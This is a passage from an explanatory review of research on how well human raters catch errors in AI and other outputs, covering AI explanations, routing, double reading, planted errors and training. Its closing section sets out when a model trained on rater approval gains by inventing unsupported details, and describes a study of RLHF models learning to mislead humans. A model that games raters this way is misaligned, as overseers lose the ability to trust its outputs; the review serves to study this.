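The three groups were about equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones, but the explanations made people much more willing to accept an answer. If the explanation group had kept its own d′ but used the full-article group's criterion, it would have missed about 29% of the wrong answers instead of 60%. The researchers' own test on the wrong answers alone is consistent with this, as it found the explanation group significantly less accurate than either of the others.

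If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and each group had kept its miss and false-alarm rates, the explanation group would have been about 95% accurate and the passage group about 84%, although the explanation group missed three times as many errors.

The estimates treat each group as one rater, and averaging people with different criteria can distort d′, so the small differences in d′ are weak evidence of real differences in sensitivity. A higher criterion (c) also doesn't show that participants became careless, because c rises if an explanation makes every answer look better by the same amount, even when people demand as much evidence of error as before.

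The researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants could not open the article, so these explanations may account for most of the errors they caught. The 60% is therefore a reason to be wary of explanations that argue for an answer, but much weaker evidence about a checker built to look for faults.

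The passages had the opposite effect on the criterion. Participants who saw them accepted significantly fewer answers than the 70% that were correct. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs didn't show whether it was correct. They would catch errors this way but also reject correct answers whose support was elsewhere in the article.

The difference between groups also depended on the kind of answer. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short facts (locations and technologies), but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. Lists and summaries take more reading to check, so people save more effort by accepting the explanation's conclusion.

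These results leave out people who didn't look at the help. Irons and colleagues excluded an article if the participant never opened the PDF, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of its five answers, or finished in under 30 seconds. They replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded. Miss rates could be higher in ordinary use, where some people would skip the evidence.

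Unexpectedly, the explanations also raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Participants who saw the explanations rated that AI 5.4 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, though they trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. They may have concluded that the answering AI was reliable because the AI that explained the answers kept agreeing with it.

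### Help that looks for faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They asked people to list as many flaws in each summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

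For some summaries, the researchers asked the writer to include a flaw that would be hard to detect. People found the intended flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the AI's critiques, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The passages were mostly between about 1,500 and 3,000 words long, and people had been told to read only as much as they needed.

A list of possible faults might make people more critical without making them more accurate. To check, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries judge whether each critique was valid. They judged 73% of the critiques written without help to be valid, and 71% of those written with it. But people with help wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary if the published averages are combined. People also criticised 78% of the model's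 own summaries with help and 54% without. Some of that increase must come from better detection, but the study had no set of faultless summaries that could show how much came from a lower threshold for complaining.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) separated the cases in which an explanation was right from those in which it was wrong. They gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Sixteen workers saw only the claim. The rest also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

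| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The rows for people who didn't see the explanation show their accuracy on the same two sets of claims. Overall accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation, and checking a claim took two and a half minutes with passages and one minute with an explanation. But people who saw a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who had no help.

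The table also makes it possible to work out how good the AI must be before explanations beat passages on average. An explanation gained 8 points over passages when it was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. The two balance when the AI is right this often:

19 / (19 + 8) ≈ 70%

Today's models would easily pass that mark on claims like these, so explanations would probably produce higher average accuracy. But the 19-point loss could remain on the claims the model gets wrong. A developer who chose between displays by average accuracy would then pick the one that makes people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

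People who saw only an explanation most often caught a wrong one by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then described a death and burial that matched the claim. People who also had the passages usually relied on those instead. When the explanation was wrong, adding passages raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but this difference was not significant with so few people.

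Showing people arguments on both sides removed most of the harm and most of the benefit of the AI's help. People could no longer take the AI's verdict as the answer, and the wrong side could sound convincing. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but the argument for the claim was just an assertion that he was third. About two-fifths of workers' explanations for their choices were that one side seemed stronger, which depends on how well a model argues as well as on the facts.

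People will use source passages when they are easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that offered people both explanations and evidence for an AI's fact-checking verdicts. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. People check citations far less in ordinary searches. Participants who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more, but this doesn't show which caused which.

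### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Even if help doesn't improve a rater's judgement much, an organisation can choose which cases the rater sees. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

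Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main account and 84.7% according to an appendix, both below the AI's figure. The raters had to search the web, so not all the evidence was in view. The paper scores only whether each verdict was right, so the results combine misses with false alarms.

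The raters did better than the AI where the AI was unsure. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. On these it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for all the others. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the set, so the gain is:

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

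That raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. With raters who saw the evidence the AI had collected, it reached 91.3%.

The method works only if the AI is more often right when it is more confident, and if people make different mistakes from the AI. The measured gain may also be too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

Routing does not correct errors the AI makes confidently. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it rated alone. At 91.3% accuracy, the whole set had about 167 wrong verdicts, so about three-quarters of them were on sentences where no human verdict counted.

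### Evidence without a conclusion

Jain and colleagues tested what help to give on the doubtful sentences by running ten versions of the task with separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. One saw only the AI's search results, and another saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six more groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

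| Shown to raters | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Reasoning and verdicts together improved accuracy most when the AI was right, but seriously reduced it when the AI was wrong. The quotations alone improved accuracy when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

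The difference may arise because, when the AI reached a wrong verdict, it had found useful evidence but misread it. Raters who saw only the evidence could still read it correctly, but those who also saw the AI's reasoning could be led into the same mistake. The quotations were real even when the verdict was wrong, because a program checked that each one matched the search results word for word. They also saved raters some searching. In Huang and colleagues' study, PhD students who audited an AI checker's verdicts similarly benefited from evidence they had not found themselves.

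The harm is better established than the benefit. The drop in accuracy caused by the reasoning and verdicts was far too large to be chance. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but quotations were the best of nine kinds of help compared with none, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

The AI also did badly on these doubtful sentences, getting only 60.5% of them right. Compared with showing quotations alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. The two displays would therefore give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 74% of the time, which is close to the 70% implied by Si and colleagues' results. Hiding the AI's conclusions made sense for these sentences, but it could lower average accuracy on easier ones.

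Showing the AI's confidence score did little to protect raters. The AI was unsure about every one of these sentences, and the score showed this to the raters who saw it. Yet when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, but the result was close to the usual cut-off for significance, so it is poor evidence that showing only a verdict is safe.

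Raters who saw the debate were no more accurate than those without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and some raters may have ignored the debate. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about debate between models trained for it.

In a further set of experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong.

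### The help stops helping

Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with the same pool of raters, many of whom had practised on it or similar tasks. Accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful ones. The latter gain was slightly larger than the one the earlier raters got from the quotations.

Among practised raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The full display, which added the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. These raters had less to gain from the AI's research, but its conclusions could still mislead them.

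The later results also cast doubt on the 91.3% figure. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues had opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before. They compared these raters, who had the quotations and often some practice, with the original raters, who had neither. When both groups came from the practised pool, sending the doubtful sentences to people gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Most of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

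The pool could have improved for other reasons, such as weaker raters dropping out. Either way, help that works in a one-hour experiment with new raters may be useless or harmful to people who do the job every week.

### Good advice that people ignore

People can rely on an AI checker too little as well as too much. Jain and colleagues' raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts but were still wrong on 14% of the doubtful sentences that the AI had judged correctly.

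In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI's estimates made 227 professional radiologists more accurate at reading chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with the AI's estimate beside the image and sometimes without it. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have improved by copying it. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average became no more accurate.

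The average concealed two opposite effects. The AI's estimate helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was in the uncertain middle range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. Leaving out a constant term, it is:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A radiologist who used both sources fully would have b and d equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's output is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The probability should rise to 80%, but with the fitted values it would rise only to about 38%.

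The AI sometimes did harm because radiologists also treated its opinion as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already allowed for a faint shadow may count it again when the AI also finds the image slightly suspicious. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Raters and AI checkers that read the same document are in a similar position. If the same plausible sentence misleads both, the checker's agreement is much less reassuring than it seems.

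In related research, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) reports the results in an interview with Alex Moehring, one of the researchers. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95%. Moehring attributed this mainly to people overrating their own information, whereas the radiologists had mostly underrated the AI's information.

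For the X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Routing cases by confidence follows similar reasoning, although Jain and colleagues did not rule out help that doesn't include the AI's opinion.

Experience can make people more likely to ignore good advice. In *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether written praise for a student followed a set of guidelines. An AI gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only a verdict, the tutors were 70.3% accurate and the Prolific group 74.2%, so both groups would have done better by always following its advice.

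| | Tutors | People from Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was right, without seeing its verdict | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong where the AI was right, after seeing its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, without seeing its verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, after seeing its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors resisted bad advice better than the others did, but they also made less use of good advice. Without help, they were no more accurate than the others, so better knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Their average age was 22, so the findings apply more to people with some training than to seasoned experts. Professionals also don't always discount an AI, as the Greek teachers corrected a harsh grade less when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague.

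Across both groups in the tutoring study, adding written reasons to the AI's verdict reduced mistakes from about 16% to 13% where the AI was right, but increased them from about 72% to 78% where it was wrong. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate overall, and both made them slower, typically from about six seconds per item to between ten and thirteen.

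## Which checking procedures catch more errors?

An organisation can also change how people check claims without giving them AI help. It can have several people judge each claim, split the text into smaller pieces, make raters point to their evidence, plant errors among the claims, or train and pay raters differently. Some of these changes help raters tell wrong claims from correct ones, while others mainly make them more likely to reject any claim.

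### Should one rejection be enough?

Suppose a rater misses 40% of wrong claims and rejects 5% of correct ones, and three such raters work independently. If any one of them can reject a claim, a wrong claim gets through only when all three miss it:

miss rate = 0.4³ = 6.4%

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Under a majority vote, a wrong claim gets through when at least two raters miss it:

miss rate = 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 35%

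The table applies both rules to 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong.

| Procedure | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40% | 5% | 20 | 48 |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% | 18 | 7 |
| Any of three can reject | 6.4% | 14% | 3 | 135 |

The majority vote removes most of the false alarms but hardly any of the misses. Even five raters voting by majority would miss 32% of the errors. Compared with a single rater, letting any rater reject a claim prevents about 17 misses but adds about 88 false alarms. Leaving wages aside, that is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

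A single rater could also reach a 6.4% miss rate by rejecting claims more readily but, with the same sensitivity, would then reject about 35% of the correct claims instead of 14%. Adding raters therefore does more than make rejection more likely.

Breast screening in the Netherlands follows the any-rejection rule: the programme recalls every woman whom either of two radiologists flags. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists had each read without knowing the other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. The second readers added 82 cancers (13% more) and 530 false alarms (23% more).

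The second readers added fewer cancers and fewer false alarms than they would have if their errors had been independent of the first readers' errors. Another 162 cancers came to light before the next screening, so the first readers had caught about 71% of the 866 known cancers. Equally skilled and independent second readers would have caught about 178 of the remaining 250, rather than 82, and added roughly 2,260 false alarms. The radiologists evidently tended to be suspicious of the same healthy women. They may also have tended to miss the same cancers, although some of the 162 may not have been visible at screening.

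A variant that takes less work gives only the disputed cases a further look. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, having pairs of radiologists discuss their disagreements raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6% and the share of women referred from 1.24% to 1.36%. It took 148 extra referrals to find 37 extra cancers, or four for each, compared with more than seven in the Dutch programme. Raters can also drop a correct rejection after discussion. One woman whom the first reader had flagged was cleared this way and later found to have cancer. The method also can't catch errors that both readers passed, because they discuss only the cases they disagree on.

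### When raters miss the same errors

The majority-vote formula for five raters, each right with probability p, is:

P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. If five raters with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right 90% of the time. The study collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

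Hard sentences can explain the shortfall. Suppose raters are right 83.5% of the time on three-quarters of the sentences and guess on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority of five is right about 85% of the time, because voting doesn't improve a guess. Now suppose the hard sentences mislead most raters, and only 36% get the answer right. If raters are right 88% of the time on the other sentences, their average is again 75%, but the majority is right only 80% of the time overall and 25% of the time on the hard sentences. These mixtures are invented, but their results are close to the two published figures.

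In the example with blind spots, adding more raters eventually makes the majority worse. A very large group would get every easy sentence right and every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of 75%, the same as one rater. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Majority voting has an error rate that no number of voters can remove exactly when shared circumstances can push the whole group below chance. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

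effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

Here γ is the correlation between votes, which runs from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. In the blind-spot example γ is 0.27, so five raters are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.7.

*A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) analyses a scheme that keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by a set margin. If independent raters are each right 75% of the time, an answer that leads by three votes has 27 to 1 odds of being correct, or 96.4% accuracy. In simulations, mixing strong and weak raters barely changed this figure, but letting raters copy earlier votes did. The paper recommends hiding earlier votes or requiring a larger lead.

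Replacing the people with several AI models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average.

### One claim at a time

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow the faithfulness rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries, then combined the verdicts using either the minimum, which fails a summary for a single bad sentence, or the mean, which gives partial credit. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models in two collections, and for three of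 the five in the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters tend to pass a summary when most of it is right.

The minimum is more sensitive to the models' mistakes, because one false alarm fails the whole summary. The researchers therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand and confirmed that the models' error rates were low enough for the test to work. But raters could produce the same pattern without averaging if they just missed some bad sentences, because they would still reject a summary with several bad sentences more often than a summary with one.

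Labels for whole summaries hide errors. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had passed even though all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the passed summaries in one collection and 2% in another. A reviewer agreed with the models in rejecting 22 of 28 sentences from the first collection and 10 of 13 from the second.

Judging each piece separately stops a rater from averaging. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared scoring a whole summary with judging each clause and averaging the verdicts, using 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical papers. With clause-by-clause judging, the typical spread between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. Some of this fall occurs because averaging many yes-or-no verdicts smooths out individual mistakes. Different people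 also scored the stories in the two conditions. Raters agreed more, but this doesn't establish that they missed fewer errors.

The same study also tested raters on planted errors. They judged 50 clauses with a changed name or an added or removed negation, and 50 unaltered ones, against stories of about 5,000 words. They were 93% accurate, which is good for such long sources. But no group judged whole summaries containing the same errors, so the test can't show how much splitting the summaries into clauses helped.

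Judging a summary clause by clause is slow: the median time was 41 seconds per clause, so 20 clauses would take about 14 minutes. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them, but raters would miss any errors in the other half.

Splitting a text into separate claims can also remove context that raters need. A rater can't check "It reopened two years later" without knowing what reopened and when it closed. Worse, an error can lie in the link between two claims. Suppose a model writes that the Harrow Lock footbridge reopened in 2021 *because* 900 people cross it each day. Splitting this sentence leaves two claims that the passage supports and drops the false explanation. Raters in the *LongEval* study reported trouble with pronouns and abbreviations, and nearly all of them said they had to read the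 entire document first. A sensible compromise is to have raters judge each claim within its paragraph and to treat the links expressed by "because" and "after" as separate claims.

### Making raters point to the evidence

A rater can click "supported" without finding any support, but this is harder when the rater has to quote the evidence. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each of 700 web pages was relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to justify their verdict.

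| Procedure | Accuracy without an excerpt | Accuracy with an excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% |
| Majority vote of five | 84% | 92% |
| One worker and one reviewer | – | 85% |

The reviewer in the last row saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt and could change the verdict. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without.

Much of the gain from requiring an excerpt may have come from discouraging guesswork. About half the pages were relevant, so 65% accuracy isn't far above chance, and Kutlu and colleagues deliberately used no entry test. Conscientious raters would probably gain less. Some careless workers may also have avoided the version that required an excerpt. *In Crowd Veritas* offers weak evidence from fact-checking that excerpts help. Its crowd workers tended to make fewer errors on statements where their justifications included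 text copied from the web page.

Requiring raters to paste an excerpt from the source would work unevenly for grounded claims, because they can paste a sentence that supports or contradicts a claim but have nothing to paste when the source never mentions it. Asking for an excerpt only when a rater accepts a claim avoids this problem and makes careless acceptance the slower option. Raters could still paste an excerpt that only partly supports the claim. For example, a rater might use the sentence about rust in "two of its four cables" to support a claim that all four are rusted, though a reviewer would then have the relevant sentence to check.

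Giving raters the passage saves them from searching for it but doesn't ensure that they read it. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), good highlights raised workers' median accuracy from 67% to 78% on one set of texts and made no difference on two others, while bad highlights could lower accuracy. Krishna and colleagues found that even highlights they had chosen by hand didn't improve accuracy, which was 92% with them and 93% without, although raters checked the first few clauses faster with the highlights.

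Linking each number to its exact source is the most precise help of this kind. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, which has a model write references to table fields instead of the values themselves. A program then fills in the values. In a sports summary, for example, readers can hover over "30" to see which player's statistic it is. The model can no longer miscopy a number, but it can still refer to the wrong field or describe a correct value falsely.

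The researchers had 60 people check summaries of basketball games against tables with hundreds of entries. Each person checked two summaries with links and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of containing one planted error. To make an error, the researchers replaced a field with another whose value was within two of the original, so a checker could see from the link that the field was wrong.

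The links reduced the average checking time from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes and made people slightly more confident, but no better at finding the errors. With about 120 verdicts in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. Participants also earned rewards for correct answers, so those without links may have searched the table more patiently than they would at work. If employers use the saved time to assign more summaries, people will check more of them without catching a larger share of the errors.

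### Planting errors on purpose

Hidden test items measure how many errors a rater misses during ordinary work. For *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), researchers mixed in old summaries containing a sentence that earlier annotators had unanimously labelled as right or wrong. The workers had already answered at least six of seven questions correctly on an entry test, but the hidden items showed that most were careless and were rushing to collect the payment. The researchers kept only those who did well.

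An error that every earlier annotator caught is probably easy, so tests like this are better for identifying careless workers than for measuring how often raters miss subtle errors. They also need many items, because a rater who misses 8 of 20 planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Planted errors can also stop raters from learning that errors are rare. Airport security uses them this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require systems that project pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto some of screeners' X-rays. Airports also use the results to identify weak screeners. The projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective because screeners may learn to spot the fakes.

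The extra work depends on how far the organisation wants to raise prevalence. In a batch of 1,000 claims with 50 errors, planting about 190 more would raise prevalence from 5% to 20% and add 19% to the work. Reaching 50% would take 900 planted errors and nearly double the work. For the earlier imaginary rater with a d′ of 2, who adjusts fully to prevalence, going from 5% to 20% would reduce the miss rate from 68% to 38% but raise the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 4.5%.

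The best evidence that planting errors helps people catch real ones is an experiment by Epping and colleagues. Including more cancerous cells among the images that came with feedback led people to miss fewer in the other images. However, the participants did not have to compare a text with a source. An organisation that plants errors in real documents must also remove them all afterwards.

### Training, bonuses and warnings

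*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training helps people find errors. The researchers randomly assigned about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received up to three papers in which the researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors.

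| Group | Major errors found, 2–3 months after training | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 |
| No training | 2.13 of 9 | 2.71 of 9 |

Training clearly helped at first, but even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the last paper, the difference between the groups was no longer significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier scores. The untrained group had improved, perhaps through practice. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether training would have made reviewers harsher on sound papers.

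Some reviewers may have missed errors because they stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. But *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, so stopping early can't explain all the misses. The planted errors were flaws of method, such as biased randomisation, and finding them takes expertise as well as attention. Training people to compare a claim with its source might work better or worse than training them to find such flaws.

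Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These averages come from a single trial and closely match the last column above, so they are probably the same evidence. The review also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their methods. A more structured approach may do better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online checklist tool detected poor reporting more accurately than journals' usual process. The people, training and tool all differed, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

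People still miss errors after a general warning. In the Moses experiments, they missed many even when they expected faulty questions. Telling people to focus on accuracy reduced the misses but did not eliminate them.

There is little evidence on incentives. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centres of cells in images, and those who knew that nobody would check their work were 7.2% less accurate, so expecting a check seems to matter. Extra pay may not matter, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant overall difference in the study by Jain and colleagues. Cen and colleagues did not test their reviewers' bonuses separately.

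Unlike a bonus for overall accuracy, paying for each error caught and deducting for each false alarm lets an organisation choose the threshold. A rater who wants to earn the most should reject a claim when:

probability of error > deduction / (payment + deduction)

If a rater earns $1 for each correct rejection and loses 10 cents for each wrong one, the rater should reject any claim with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. This works only if someone can establish which rejections were right, and planting errors is an easy way to do that for part of the work.

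### Which procedures have the best evidence?

This ranking reflects how well the evidence shows that each procedure reduces misses, not how large the reduction is.

| Procedure | Best evidence | Evidence from model output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader, either can reject | Nearly 100,000 mammograms | No direct test |
| Short training | Randomised trial, with a small gain that may fade | No direct test |
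| Planted errors that raise prevalence | Field experiment with images of cells | No direct test |
| Required excerpt | Large gain in judging web pages, perhaps mostly from less guessing | No direct test |
| Splitting into claims | Raters agree more, and labels for whole summaries hide errors | Tested for agreement, not for misses |
| Bonuses and warnings | Little evidence, with mixed results | One bonus tested, no significant gain |
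| Links to source fields | Faster checking, no more errors found | Tested directly |

Majority voting isn't in the table because it mainly removes false alarms. The second review in Cen and colleagues' captioning project is the closest to a test of the top procedure on model output, but its reviewers weren't independent because they saw the first expert's critique. None of the studies here measured how the top four procedures change the miss rate when people compare a model's claims with a source. Requiring an excerpt would be the easiest of the four to try, since it needs no extra raters and added only about two seconds per item for experienced workers.

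## What do these misses mean for training models and for scalable oversight?

When raters' verdicts become training data, a model may learn to make more of the errors that raters miss. Whether this happens depends on how consistent the misses are.

Suppose raters give the wrong verdict at random on 20% of claims of every kind. They accept 80% of correct claims and 20% of wrong ones, so with enough verdicts a reward model will still learn to score correct claims higher. Now suppose the raters catch nearly every wrong name but accept 70% of invented sums of money, such as the £2 million repair bill for the Harrow Lock footbridge. Collecting more verdicts only gives a more precise estimate of that 70%, and a model trained to score well can learn that invented sums usually earn approval. In the captioning project by Cen and colleagues, the critiques with needed corrections deleted had a similar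 fault, and training on them left a model barely better than guessing.

### When does an unsupported detail pay?

Suppose that an unsupported detail earns a reward of g when the rater accepts it, because it makes the answer look fuller, and costs l when the rater catches it. If the rater misses a share m of such details, adding one changes the expected reward by:

mg − (1 − m)l

This is above zero when:

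m > l / (g + l)

If a model loses as much reward for a caught invented detail as it gains for an accepted one, inventing details raises its expected reward once raters miss more than 50% of them. The threshold is 75% if the loss is three times the gain, and 25% if the loss is a third of the gain. With equal gain and loss, inventing details would raise expected reward with the participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment who had only an AI's explanation and missed roughly 60% of errors, but not with those who had the full article and missed about a quarter.

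A model that is guessing has better odds, because the guess may be right. Suppose g = l and the rater, as in the first worked example, misses 40% of wrong claims and accepts about 95% of correct ones. Adding a guess then raises the model's expected reward if the guess has more than about an 18% chance of being right. However, this rater accepts true details far more often than false ones, so a model that can find the true detail gets more reward on average by giving it. Consistent misses therefore do the most damage where the model doesn't know the answer or would need a lot of effort to find it.

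An average miss rate can also hide the problem. Suppose raters miss 75% of one kind of error, which makes up a quarter of all errors, and 15% of the rest, so that they miss 30% overall. If g = l, the model gains on average only from errors of the first kind. As training removes the others, the overall miss rate rises from 30% towards 75%, even though the raters are as careful as before. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen when AI agents do safety research, with the agents' mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

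### An experiment on training for approval

The main experiment on this question is dated, since it used small models from 2023. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's errors harder to catch. In one task, the model answered reading-comprehension questions from a set called QuALITY, about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS.

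For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated earlier human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward roughly imitated human evaluators, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

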